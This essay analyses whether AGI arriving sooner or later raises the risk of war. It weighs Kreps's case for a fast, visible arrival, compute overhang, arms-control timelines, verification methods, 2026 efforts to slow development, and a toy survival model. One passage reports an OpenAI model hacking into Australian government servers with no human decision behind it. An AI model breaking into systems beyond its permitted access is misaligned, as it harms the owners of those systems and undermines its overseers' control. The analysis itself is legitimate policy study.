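In a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon considers these attacks a greater danger than a planned war between nuclear powers. A state considering biological weapons has to fear retaliation and the infection of its own people, but a lone attacker may have no territory to threaten and may not care about surviving. Fearon writes that if AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, contagious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Even if only one person in ten million were willing, that would be 800 people.

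He expects propaganda to spread in the same way. Small groups could use AGI to run more effective influence campaigns, which would make people trust their governments and each other less. A distrustful public might then ignore warnings or refuse a vaccine after a biological attack.

Fearon presents this ranking as a guess. It depends on whether AGI can replace laboratory skill and industrial equipment as well as knowledge, and the biological evidence so far suggests that AI has not done this for novices. The ranking is more convincing over a longer period, as automated laboratories and cheaper equipment remove some of these obstacles.

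He sees some hope because the United States and China would both be victims. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even while they threatened each other. Biology is harder to control because the same research produces medicines, and inspectors would struggle to tell weapons research from medical research. American and Chinese specialists have discussed AI and security since 2019 in a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Brookings reports that some of them have examined whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by others, though the specialists do not speak for their governments.

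### Blaming the wrong state

An attack by a small group could also start the great-power conflict that Fearon thinks unlikely, if the victim blames a rival state. In February 1998 intruders broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Officials suspected the Iraqi government, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them.

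Attackers can also create this confusion deliberately. Malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korea. The American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, some officials and commentators suspected Iraq. Almost seven years later, the FBI named an American army scientist as the culprit.

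AI could make such mistakes more likely. Investigators have often treated a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, but that inference weakens if small groups can mount equally sophisticated attacks. Many attackers may also use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and available, so investigators would learn little about who was responsible from traces of a Chinese model. Fearon adds that some groups will have ambiguous ties to a state, which makes it hard to respond even when the attacker is correctly identified.

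Fear of a rival's AGI would make officials more likely to mistake a criminal attack for a state's. Suppose a criminal gang shuts down an American data centre for ransom in 2028, while officials believe that China is desperate to stop an AGI project there. Because they already expect sabotage, they may take the attack for the start of a preventive campaign by China. Deterrence by threatened sabotage has the same weakness, because it leads each side to suspect the other of causing any serious failure.

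AI systems can cause a similar confusion without any human attacker. In September 2026, during President Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, argues that the incident raised the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's servers instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

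None of the mistaken suspicions described above led to war with the wrong country. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that wars don't start by accident because leaders still have to decide that fighting is worthwhile, and he considers the historical evidence for this strong. A false accusation is therefore most dangerous during a crisis, when leaders are already close to that decision. Investigators took about three weeks to trace the teenagers in 1998, and a government that expected its rival to have AGI within a month might not wait that long.

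## The argument that a faster arrival is more stable

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a quick arrival of AGI could be safer than a slow one. She thinks the main danger on the way to AGI is bad information, such as a false report that leads officials to blame a rival state for a teenager's break-in. Two other reasons to hope for an early date are that a delay might leave more computing power available when AGI arrives, which could make the takeoff faster, and that it might bring in more competitors.

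### Kreps's argument step by step

Kreps first claims that states miscalculate mainly because they are uncertain about each other, and only secondarily because their weapons are powerful. In her view, most crises escalate because governments misread each other's signals, intentions or limits, though neither side wants war.

She then argues that uncertainty is worst in the years before AGI. Governments can't easily see each other's progress, and private companies do much of the most advanced work on their own schedules. A foreign government might mistake one company's hurried launch for national policy. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for such mistakes.

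It follows that passing through the period quickly would be safer, provided other governments can see it happening. Governments that can follow a rival's progress and roughly agree about the risks will know better what to expect.

In the last step, AGI itself reduces the uncertainty. Kreps describes it as "cognitive infrastructure", meaning a system that helps leaders think through a crisis rather than one that aims their weapons. Before ordering a blockade, a president could ask the system how the blockade would affect the other country's politics, or which armed groups might join the fight. Kreps considers a single AGI under the United Nations implausible. Instead, governments and companies would build their own simulators and agree on common tests, starting assumptions and output formats. If both sides' simulators predicted similar dangers from a blockade, their diplomats would at least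 begin from the same forecast.

She assumes a moderate level of transparency, in which the main governments and competing companies can see test results and the scale of each other's training, but not the designs or the training data. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties may come sooner.

### What survives if the assumptions are false

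If AGI arrives in 2028, there is little to gain from hurrying. Bringing AGI forward from 25 years away to 15 would remove a decade of mutual suspicion, whereas a cut from 24 months to 18 would remove only half a year. That shorter cut would also leave rivals with a quarter less time to agree on common simulators and learn to trust them. A near date makes the long period of suspicion that Kreps fears less likely, but it also makes her recommendation less useful.

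The loss of transparency would weaken her case more. If progress were fast and hidden, a rival would have less time to interpret any signs it saw. The claim that uncertainty is dangerous would still hold, but it is a reason for openness whether progress is fast or slow.

Transparency is a serious "confounding factor", as Kreps calls it, because she compares a fast approach that others can see with a slow one that they can't. She doesn't show that the fast, visible approach is safer than a slow, visible one, which would also give governments accurate information and more time to use it. She might reply that rivals could not stay that open for 25 years. Even then, a shorter period would reduce the total danger only if hurrying did not make each year proportionately more dangerous.

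### Whether racing makes progress harder to see

Kreps accepts that disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may fall behind, and China might expect secrecy to help it plan for crises or deceive opponents. She hopes rivals could begin with small steps they can check, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and watching for the electricity use typical of large training runs. She also welcomes the Trump administration's support for open-weight models in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, because outsiders can test those models independently.

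These measures give a rival only partial information. A data centre's electricity use shows that something large is running, but not whether it is a video service or a military planner. Open weights show only the systems a developer has chosen to publish, and a rival would worry most about the unpublished ones.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic gave METR a good deal of access for a company in a close contest, but then redacted much of METR's evidence. Racing gives developers a reason to withhold facts that would reassure a foreign government, because those facts may also help a competitor.

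The collection's editors think the choice between Kreps's view and that of Miles Brundage, who expects hurried developers to cut corners, depends partly on whether competition makes transparency less likely even after AGI exists. So far developers still disclose information, but competition has led them to leave out some of the details that a worried rival would most want to see.

### Jervis and the limits of better information

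Kreps takes her account of the security dilemma from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and treats ambiguity as its core, but some of Jervis's examples contain very little ambiguity. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade. Any navy able to do that could also seize German colonies and merchant ships, whatever the British intended. Warships are easy to count, and the Germans fully understood the threat. An AGI that runs a country's economy and could also run its wars would alarm a neighbour in the same way, even if the neighbour knew exactly what it could do.

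Jervis also points out that leaders cannot bind their successors. A state that is content today may want more after an election or a coup. AGI might help predict such changes, but it could not guarantee that a government's promises would be kept, so the fear behind preventive attacks would remain.

According to Jervis, the dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. AGI makes the second condition hard to meet, because the same computers can design medicines and plan missile strikes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to deal with this. Its members would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware or adding watermarks that others could verify.

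Nobody yet knows whether AGI will favour attackers or defenders. If it favours attackers, better information could make a crisis worse, because both governments would know that striking first would give them the advantage.

How much uncertainty matters also depends on how badly a mistake would hurt. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see whether a disturbance in Europe became a threat, because it was an island with a stable government. Austria had strong neighbours and felt it had to act early. A country can widen what Jervis calls its "margin of time and error" by hiding its missiles or protecting its networks, even if it learns nothing new about its rival. This work takes years, so a later arrival would give countries more time to do it.

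### The crises of 1945 to 1962

Kreps uses the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba as her historical evidence. They support her first step better than her second, because they all happened after the atomic bomb arrived.

The Korean War is her best example. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion in 1950 partly because he thought the United States would probably stay out. American leaders then dismissed China's warnings that it would enter the war. But these were mistakes about what the other side would do, not about how far a new technology had advanced.

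The Cuban missile crisis partly contradicts her. In October 1961, a month after American analysts stopped believing in a missile gap, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, said publicly that the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union. Historians often count this exposed weakness among Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. Better information therefore helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the period. Once the crisis began, ignorance added to the danger, because the Americans planning an invasion did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons.

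Kreps could reply that the uncertain period really ended when both countries had forces that could survive a first strike, which made relations steadier. But that happened many years after the first bomb. By analogy, the most uncertain years might come after the first AGI.

A rival would be uncertain about how quickly the system was improving, whether anyone had copied it and whether its owners could control it. People might not even agree that AGI had arrived, since they already disagree about today's systems.

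AGI's own forecasts might settle some of these doubts, but Kreps warns that leaders could treat them as neutral truth and that small errors could build up. If a forecast has ten steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. She wants armed forces to test the systems early and keep records of known faults, as they do for aircraft.

Agreement between two simulators would not prove that either was right. British leaders in the 1930s were so anxious not to provoke an insecure Germany that they misjudged Hitler, and two governments using similar models could share a similar error. Each government would also have an incentive to feed false information into a shared system. Useful crisis forecasts may not require AGI, and if a more limited system can provide them, governments can get much of the benefit without rushing to build AGI.

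### The argument from stockpiled computing power

The second reason to prefer an early arrival is that chips become cheaper and more plentiful every year, so whoever completes AGI later will have more of them to run it on. AI researchers call this reserve of available computing power a "compute overhang".

Suppose a company owns a million chips and each copy of its AGI needs 10,000 of them, so it can run 100 copies. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, the same spending buys 32 times as much computing power a decade later, enough for 3,200 copies. The extra copies could work on improving AI, which might make the takeoff much faster.

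Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, he reported that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. They expected an early arrival to make coordination easier and to leave less unused computing power. Altman also wrote that a slower takeoff would be "easier to make safe" and that society would adjust better to a gradual transition.

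Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that developers in 2023 were nowhere near the largest training runs they could afford, so an AGI built then would have had a lot of spare hardware to expand into. Another thought he meant that if everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years, chips might improve so much that it could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

Altman's argument is much stronger if developers stop for ten years and then finish quickly, with a decade of better hardware available at once, than if AGI takes ten years because the problem is hard. In that case, developers use new chips as they arrive, and AI improves along the way.

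*Taboo compute overhang*, another LessWrong discussion, shows that researchers use the term in several incompatible ways. One commenter distinguishes how much training runs could grow before AGI from how much more intelligence the same hardware could produce afterwards, once AI has found better algorithms. The commenter thinks an early arrival clearly means a smaller overhang in the second sense. This is doubtful, because a company that reached AGI early through sheer computing power might have wasteful algorithms, which would leave more room for sudden improvement.

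Some reserve would exist whenever AGI arrived, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) argues that the hardware that trained an AGI resembling today's language models could run millions of copies of it at once. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar point. It adds that an AI needing much of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that need far less. There is room for such gains, since a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb and a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city.

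### How spending on chips has changed the argument

Altman argued for reaching AGI while chips were scarce, but he reportedly held talks about raising up to $7 trillion to produce more of them. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, contrasts the two. His defenders could say that more chips would start the takeoff earlier and so spread it over a longer time. A commenter on the essay replies that this follows only if the takeoff must end on a fixed date, and extra chips could bring the end forward too.

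Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of that spending is for data centres.

Because of this spending, developers now use far more of the available hardware for AI, so a new algorithm is less likely to open up a large reserve of hardware not yet used for it. But the spending has also added chips, and many more would exist when an AGI was built in 2028 than in 2023, so the opportunity to build one before chips became plentiful has largely passed. The AGI's owner could switch machines from serving customers to running copies of it.

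The argument still applies to a pause that covers only software. If developers stopped training larger models for five years while factories kept making better chips, they would resume with a large reserve of computing power. In the same essay, Altman suggested that leading developers might one day agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. That limit could create the reserve he feared unless it also covered chip production or data centre construction.

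### Why a late arrival may mean a slower takeoff

Forethought expects the opposite relationship between date and speed. AI can speed up its own improvement by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. The software loop is the fastest and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early AGI would probably bring a fast, software-driven takeoff. A late arrival would also be a sign that each improvement is difficult or expensive, which would slow progress after AGI too.

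Forethought and Altman could both be right, because Forethought's second reason is an inference from a late date, while Altman's argument is about the effects of a deliberate delay. If AGI has not arrived by 2045, the problem was probably hard, so the takeoff will probably be slow. A pause would not make the problem any harder, so the takeoff after it could still be fast, especially if chip production had continued. On balance, Forethought's case is the better guide to an arrival that is late for technical reasons, but stockpiled computing power is a real concern for anyone designing a pause.

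### The argument that an early race has fewer contenders

Altman's other reason was that a short timeline would make coordination easier. In early 2023 only a few companies, mostly American or British, were near the frontier. Several of their leaders took the dangers of AI seriously, and a small group of executives can negotiate directly. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams raises the chance of disaster, which supports the general point.

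Forethought gives some numbers for the related idea that an early race would have a clearer leader. One of its two estimators guessed how the odds depend on when AI can do all AI research by itself:

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Some country gains a decisive strategic advantage | The United States, not China, wins the race |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% | 95% |
| 2035 | 75% | 80% |
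| 2045 | 60% | 50% |

The other estimator's probabilities for a decisive advantage add up to 95%, 85% and 85%. Both estimators describe parts of their reasoning as guesses. They agree that an early arrival is more likely to produce a single dominant state, but differ on how much a later date would change this.

A company that hurries to finish before others join the race may attract them by succeeding. By late 2026 the race no longer seemed to have few contenders, and Moonshot had edged past OpenAI and Google on one public index. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI were all founded in 2023, the year of Altman's essay. Their founders had many motives, but ChatGPT's success had shown investors how much money there might be in the field. One commenter on the essay thought releasing ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made the race worse.

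Some coordination is still possible with these numbers, as the White House accord of September 2026 showed. But the accord left out every Chinese developer, so it did nothing about the competitor that American officials mention most.

A clear leader would solve the problem of a close race but could create a more dangerous problem. Jervis observes that a state that becomes invulnerable by growing much stronger than the rest can exploit them from safety, and they arm themselves in response. The early nuclear age supports this. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly.

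The same fear can drive the leader. In the debate over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get one first. Jervis quotes the supporters' answer: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." President Truman sided with the supporters in 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955.

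A large enough lead might still prevent a war. Forethought considers the possibility that, in a very sudden takeoff, one side would gain a decisive advantage before the other noticed a reason to fight. This would be stable only in the sense that nobody could resist the winner. It also requires the secrecy that Kreps wants to avoid. A rival that could follow the leader's progress would have a warning and a motive to attack, but hiding that progress would leave the uncertainty in place. Her argument is therefore hard to reconcile with the argument for a clear leader.

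### Observations that would favour each side

Several developments over the next few years would make one view more convincing than the other:

| What to watch | Would favour a faster arrival | Would favour a slower one |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers let inspectors publish more as AI improves | Redactions grow as progress speeds up |
| Rivals' reactions | Governments become calmer after seeing a rival's real progress | Clear evidence of a rival's lead sets off a crash programme or sabotage |
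| Forecasting | AI predicts foreign governments' decisions well, and rivals accept its warnings | Each government trusts only its own system, or both make the same mistakes |
| Use of hardware | AI improves in small steps as developers add chips | A new algorithm brings a large jump on existing machines |
| Contenders | More developers come close to the front each year | Companies merge or drop out, leaving fewer to coordinate |

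The evidence on disclosure would be easy to misread. A fuller METR report on Anthropic next year, for example, could mean that the company had become more open, or that it had fallen so far behind that it had fewer secrets worth keeping.

A war game could test Kreps's central claim more directly. Organisers would give some teams accurate reports on a rival's AI and others only ambiguous signs, and would vary the rival's lead separately. If she is right, the well-informed teams should attack or escalate less often, even when the reports show they are behind.

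## What extra years would change, and what they would cost

Each extra year before AGI gives rivals more time to misread each other, which is why Kreps would shorten the wait. It also gives them more time to negotiate, though how much they could settle depends on how long such agreements take.

### How long nuclear agreements took

| Agreement | Starting point | Signed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
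| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | 8 months |
| Partial test ban | Formal talks, October 1958 | August 1963 | Almost 5 years |
| SALT I, which limited missile launchers and missile defences | American proposal, early 1967 | May 1972 | Over 5 years |
| INF Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles | Formal talks, November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years |

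The hotline was negotiated quickly because it limited nobody's weapons and gave neither side anything to check. The last round of test-ban talks took less than two weeks, but only after the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. They had argued for years about how many inspections each country would allow on its own soil. A treaty that also banned underground tests was not ready until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

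Formal talks took up only half of the time in the SALT I row. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had delayed their start by more than a year. Both countries already had satellites that could count the other's launchers, so they didn't have to invent a way to check the agreement first. The INF Treaty needed more than satellites. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), new methods of verifying missiles made the treaty possible.

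All four efforts began more than a decade after the first atomic bomb. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee AI chips, adds that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons took decades to build and still have serious gaps. It cites Belfield, who expects that comparable institutions for AI could take "years or decades".

On this record, if AGI arrived in January 2028, two governments that started in January 2027 could have a hotline by then, but they would probably not have a limit on AI development until about 2032. A crisis might speed them up. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. They add that states might still refuse to cooperate on AI unless they could check each other's compliance.

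### Why AI resists arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that more time would produce an AI arms control agreement like SALT I. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military versions look almost the same and both are integrated into much of the economy and the armed forces.

Governments can tolerate inspections of nuclear power more easily than inspections of AI, because an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector who wanted to know what an AI model was for might have to see its algorithms, its training data and the places where the army uses it. That could expose both a company's trade secrets and a country's military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments will refuse such inspections even when both sides would gain from restraint.

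They would therefore leave AI itself alone and try to keep AI weapons distinguishable from civilian products. They use rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Military planners then moved missiles into hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept their launchers above ground and built them to lift heavy loads. The planners wanted missiles that could survive an attack, but their decision also made it easier to tell the two kinds of rocket apart.

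The "AI cartel" that Vaynman and Volpe propose would create such differences on purpose, through markings and separate hardware. Its member states and companies would also record how military systems reach decisions, audit one another, and supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear technology, already works in a similar way.

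Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells at a higher price, and some large retailers will not stock any other kind. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the United States stayed out. Governments also buy a lot of AI and could require suppliers to follow the cartel's rules.

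A state could cheat on this scheme by leaving the marking off a military system, and the audits meant to catch it would raise the same fears about exposing secrets as any other inspection. Vaynman and Volpe admit that their cartel works only if cheating brings a small and short-lived advantage, and if the first state to build AGI does not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. A government that expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage believes that neither condition holds, and is also the most likely to race or attack.

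Extra years could make an agreement easier or harder to reach. Vaynman and Volpe assumed in 2025 that AGI could arrive in five to ten years, which would leave a short but useful period for setting standards. They also think the opportunity is shrinking, because armed forces will find it harder to separate military from civilian AI once both are in wide use. If governments spend the extra years installing unmarked AI in their weapons, an agreement could be harder to reach in 2040 than in 2028.

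### How long verification would take

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about rules for data centres. They accept that AI involves many secrets, but they think computers can check compliance without revealing them. In their scheme, special hardware in each country's data centres would give every large computation a digital seal that identifies its data without revealing it. The country would later bring the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Software there would check whether the data matched the seals and obeyed the rules, and would report only the result.

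A simpler version already exists. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which participants inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data. The demonstration relied on security features that chip makers already sell to businesses. Harack thinks these features are good enough for commercial models but would not trust them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

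Baker and colleagues describe six ways of catching a cheat: security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that record things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add inspectors who would count chips and install cameras. The methods differ greatly in how soon governments could use them:

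| Method | When governments could use it |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras (Scher and Thiergart) | At once, if the other country lets them in |
| Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews (Baker and colleagues) | After little preparation |
| Private checks on commercial models (Harack) | Now, with existing technology |
| A tamper-proof processor added to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Design and testing in under two years, then installation |
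| Rules for what data centres compute (Harack and colleagues) | After a few years of serious effort |
| Detailed rules for AI weapons (Harack and colleagues) | Only to a limited extent, even after five years |

The methods that are ready soonest tend to be the most intrusive or the least certain. Extra years would mainly let governments replace foreign inspectors with devices that reveal less. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that physical access can often stand in for missing technology. A government frightened enough to admit inspectors could therefore do without some of the research.

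These estimates are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage worked on both of the 2025 studies and Aaron Scher worked on both his own report and the one by Harack and colleagues. Several estimates assume "serious" effort, so their timelines begin when governments start funding the work. Five years of work starting in January 2027 would end in January 2032, and any negotiation that had to wait for the technology would push the date later.

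Monitoring technology may not improve as smoothly as a timetable suggests. An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every very large training run in advance. Better analysis of the monitoring data would catch more violations, but it would also reveal more about whatever else the other country was doing. Opponents at home could then demand further protection, which might undo the gain. Algorithms also improve, so a limit on the size of training runs would allow more capable models each year.

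### Attempts to gain time in 2026

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which has more than 1,300 signatories by the count of IFP, an American think tank. They claimed that the leading companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should build the means to control its speed. According to tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate pause but would take longer to help.

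tomsmilton quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying at the World Economic Forum that he would rather AGI arrive in five to ten years, as Demis Hassabis forecast, than in one or two, as he forecast himself. But Amodei said he could not choose the slower timetable because rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach.

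By September Dario Amodei was asking for an extra year or two. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination across the industry, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both companies had paused some of their own work that summer, but the pauses known to have ended lasted only weeks.

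A year or two would be enough to set up a hotline and perhaps to design the add-on processor. It would not be enough for a treaty if talks moved at the pace of SALT I, but fear of AI could speed them up, as the Cuban missile crisis did for earlier talks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets no fixed time limit. Under its draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips until development could continue safely. People could keep using today's AI.

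The two governments have begun with something much smaller. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963. It could help prevent mistakes if, for example, an American company's AI accidentally broke into a Chinese ministry, and neither side has to give anything up to use it.

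IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on fast-improving AI and to prepare verification. The governments may first have to decide who should attend. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American institution is clearly in charge of testing models, let alone negotiating about them with China. In Beijing, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army all have an interest, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of advanced models. Agreeing on who is responsible costs little and needs no new technology, so it would be a sensible use of even a few extra months.

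### Whether a delay would be wasted or help a rival

Bostrom, who worked with Armstrong and Shulman on the racing model, lists many ways a pause could backfire (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). People might pause too early, see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Rules might produce paperwork without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. The agreement could also create a new cause of conflict if one country accused another of cheating.

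Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are. The record of voluntary preparation gives some reason for pessimism, since English hospitals had 59 days to install the fix that would have stopped WannaCry and many did not. But the hospitals did not know an attack was coming. A delay with an agreed list of tasks, such as tracing chips and training inspectors, would be harder to waste than one that only postponed a deadline.

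The objection that delay helps a rival applies when only one side slows down. If an American company is eight months ahead and pauses alone for six, its lead shrinks to two months. If its competitor pauses for the same six months, the lead stays at eight. By most measures the American lead is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants, so American companies would fall behind if they took that much time alone.

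Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other industries. He estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind American ones. If he is right, a short American pause would probably not let a Chinese state programme reach superintelligence first. Chinese companies could still catch up, and the government could change its aims if it saw an opportunity.

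Some Americans want to gain time by slowing China instead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer lead over China would give the United States more time to manage risks and a stronger position in negotiations. Anthropic made a related case in May, warning in a report summarised by Fudan University that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of the leaders by using gaps in export controls, computers abroad and the outputs of American models.

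A longer lead would allow a longer pause, but it could also give the rival more reason to attack preventively and less reason to sign an agreement that would keep it permanently behind. A lead of about a year might be useful to both sides if the leading country visibly used the time for safety, but China would have to trust the United States to do so.

### Exposure against preparation: an illustration

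The earlier example about malicious use compared AGI arriving in one year with AGI arriving in thirteen. A similar calculation that also includes war and disease can show how long a wait is best. Its numbers are also invented, and it illustrates the trade-off between exposure and preparation rather than giving a forecast.

Suppose that until AGI arrives there is a risk, r, of a catastrophe each year from war, disease or the misuse of earlier AI. AGI's arrival then brings a single further risk. It would be 20% today, but preparation reduces it to about 7% after ten years. If the world survives the arrival, the danger ends. With T years until AGI, the chance of surviving both the wait and the arrival is

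(1 − r)^T × (1 − 0.2e^(−T/10))

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the arrival.

| Yearly risk, r | AGI now | In 2 years | In 8 years | In 14 years | In 30 years | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 83% | 87% | 89% | 85% | 14 years |
| 1% | 80% | 82% | 84% | 83% | 73% | 8 years |
| 2% | 80% | 80% | 77% | 72% | 54% | Under 2 years |
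| 3% | 80% | 79% | 71% | 62% | 40% | None |

The answer depends on the yearly risk, r, because preparation has diminishing returns while each year of exposure reduces the odds of survival by the same proportion. The first year of waiting improves the odds of surviving AGI's arrival by about 2.4%, but the fifteenth improves them by only 0.5%. Waiting is worthwhile only until the gain from another year falls to r. Bostrom credits this rule to Binder, who published a similar model in 2021. If r is above about 2.5%, even a short wait does more harm than good.

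Choosing the best date may matter less than using the time well. With a yearly risk of 2%, the ideal wait raises the chance of survival only from 80% to 80.3%. Halving the risk from AGI's arrival immediately would raise it to 90%. If people prepared about three times as fast, so that the 10 in the formula became a 3, the best wait would be nearly four years and the chance of survival would be 87%. If they wasted the delay and the risk from AGI's arrival stayed at 20%, each year of waiting would only lower the chance of survival.

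If AGI cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1.5% instead of ending it, each year of waiting would add only half a percentage point of avoidable risk, and the best wait would again be about 14 years. So someone who believes the world is very dangerous can still favour a long wait if they think AGI would do little to make it safer.

Governments can also change r. A working incident channel and better defences against disease would lower it, while a long standoff between frightened rivals would raise it. The agreements described above could therefore make it safer to wait for agreements that take longer.

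### Forethought's estimates for three dates

In January 2026 two Forethought researchers, named in their paper as Mia and Will, attempted such a comparison. They asked how good the long-term future would be if AI could do all AI research by itself by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In each case, they assumed that AI systems would not seize power.

Each estimated the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes such as war and engineered disease, control by people with bad values, and too little reflection or cooperation to act on good values. They multiplied the four chances to get an overall score, roughly the chance of a nearly ideal future.

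| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Chance of avoiding war and other catastrophes (Mia, Will) | Overall score (Mia, Will) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 97%, 98.5% | 0.21, 0.044 |
| 2035 | 96%, 97% | 0.27, 0.068 |
| 2045 | 95%, 95.5% | 0.14, 0.043 |

(Mia's published figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which leaves the order unchanged.)

Considering only war and disease, both researchers think the earliest date is slightly safer than later ones. They expect later dates to bring better policies and more time for treaties, but also more years in which a great-power war could start or somebody could make a biological weapon. Taken literally, the difference is only 0.1% to 0.2% of extra risk for each year of waiting, after allowing for better preparation. In the illustration above, a yearly risk that low would justify waiting 25 years or more.

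The overall scores favour 2035 for reasons that have little to do with war. Both researchers expect a sudden takeoff in 2027 to make it easier for a few people to seize power, and both think China is more likely to win the race by 2045. They left the risk of AI takeover out of the scores, but they say it is probably higher on a short timeline, so including it would count against 2027.

The two researchers put little weight on this ranking. They had expected the latest date to rank first and were surprised by the effect of their assumption about China. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, "could easily" have ranked 2027 first.

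We can use Mia's figures to test the assumption about China. She gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage in the 2027 case, 30% in the 2035 case and 50% in the 2045 case. If China wins, she puts the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost everything at 50%. If the United States wins, she puts it at 22% in the 2027 case and 7% in the 2045 case, because a slower takeoff gives institutions more time to resist a coup.

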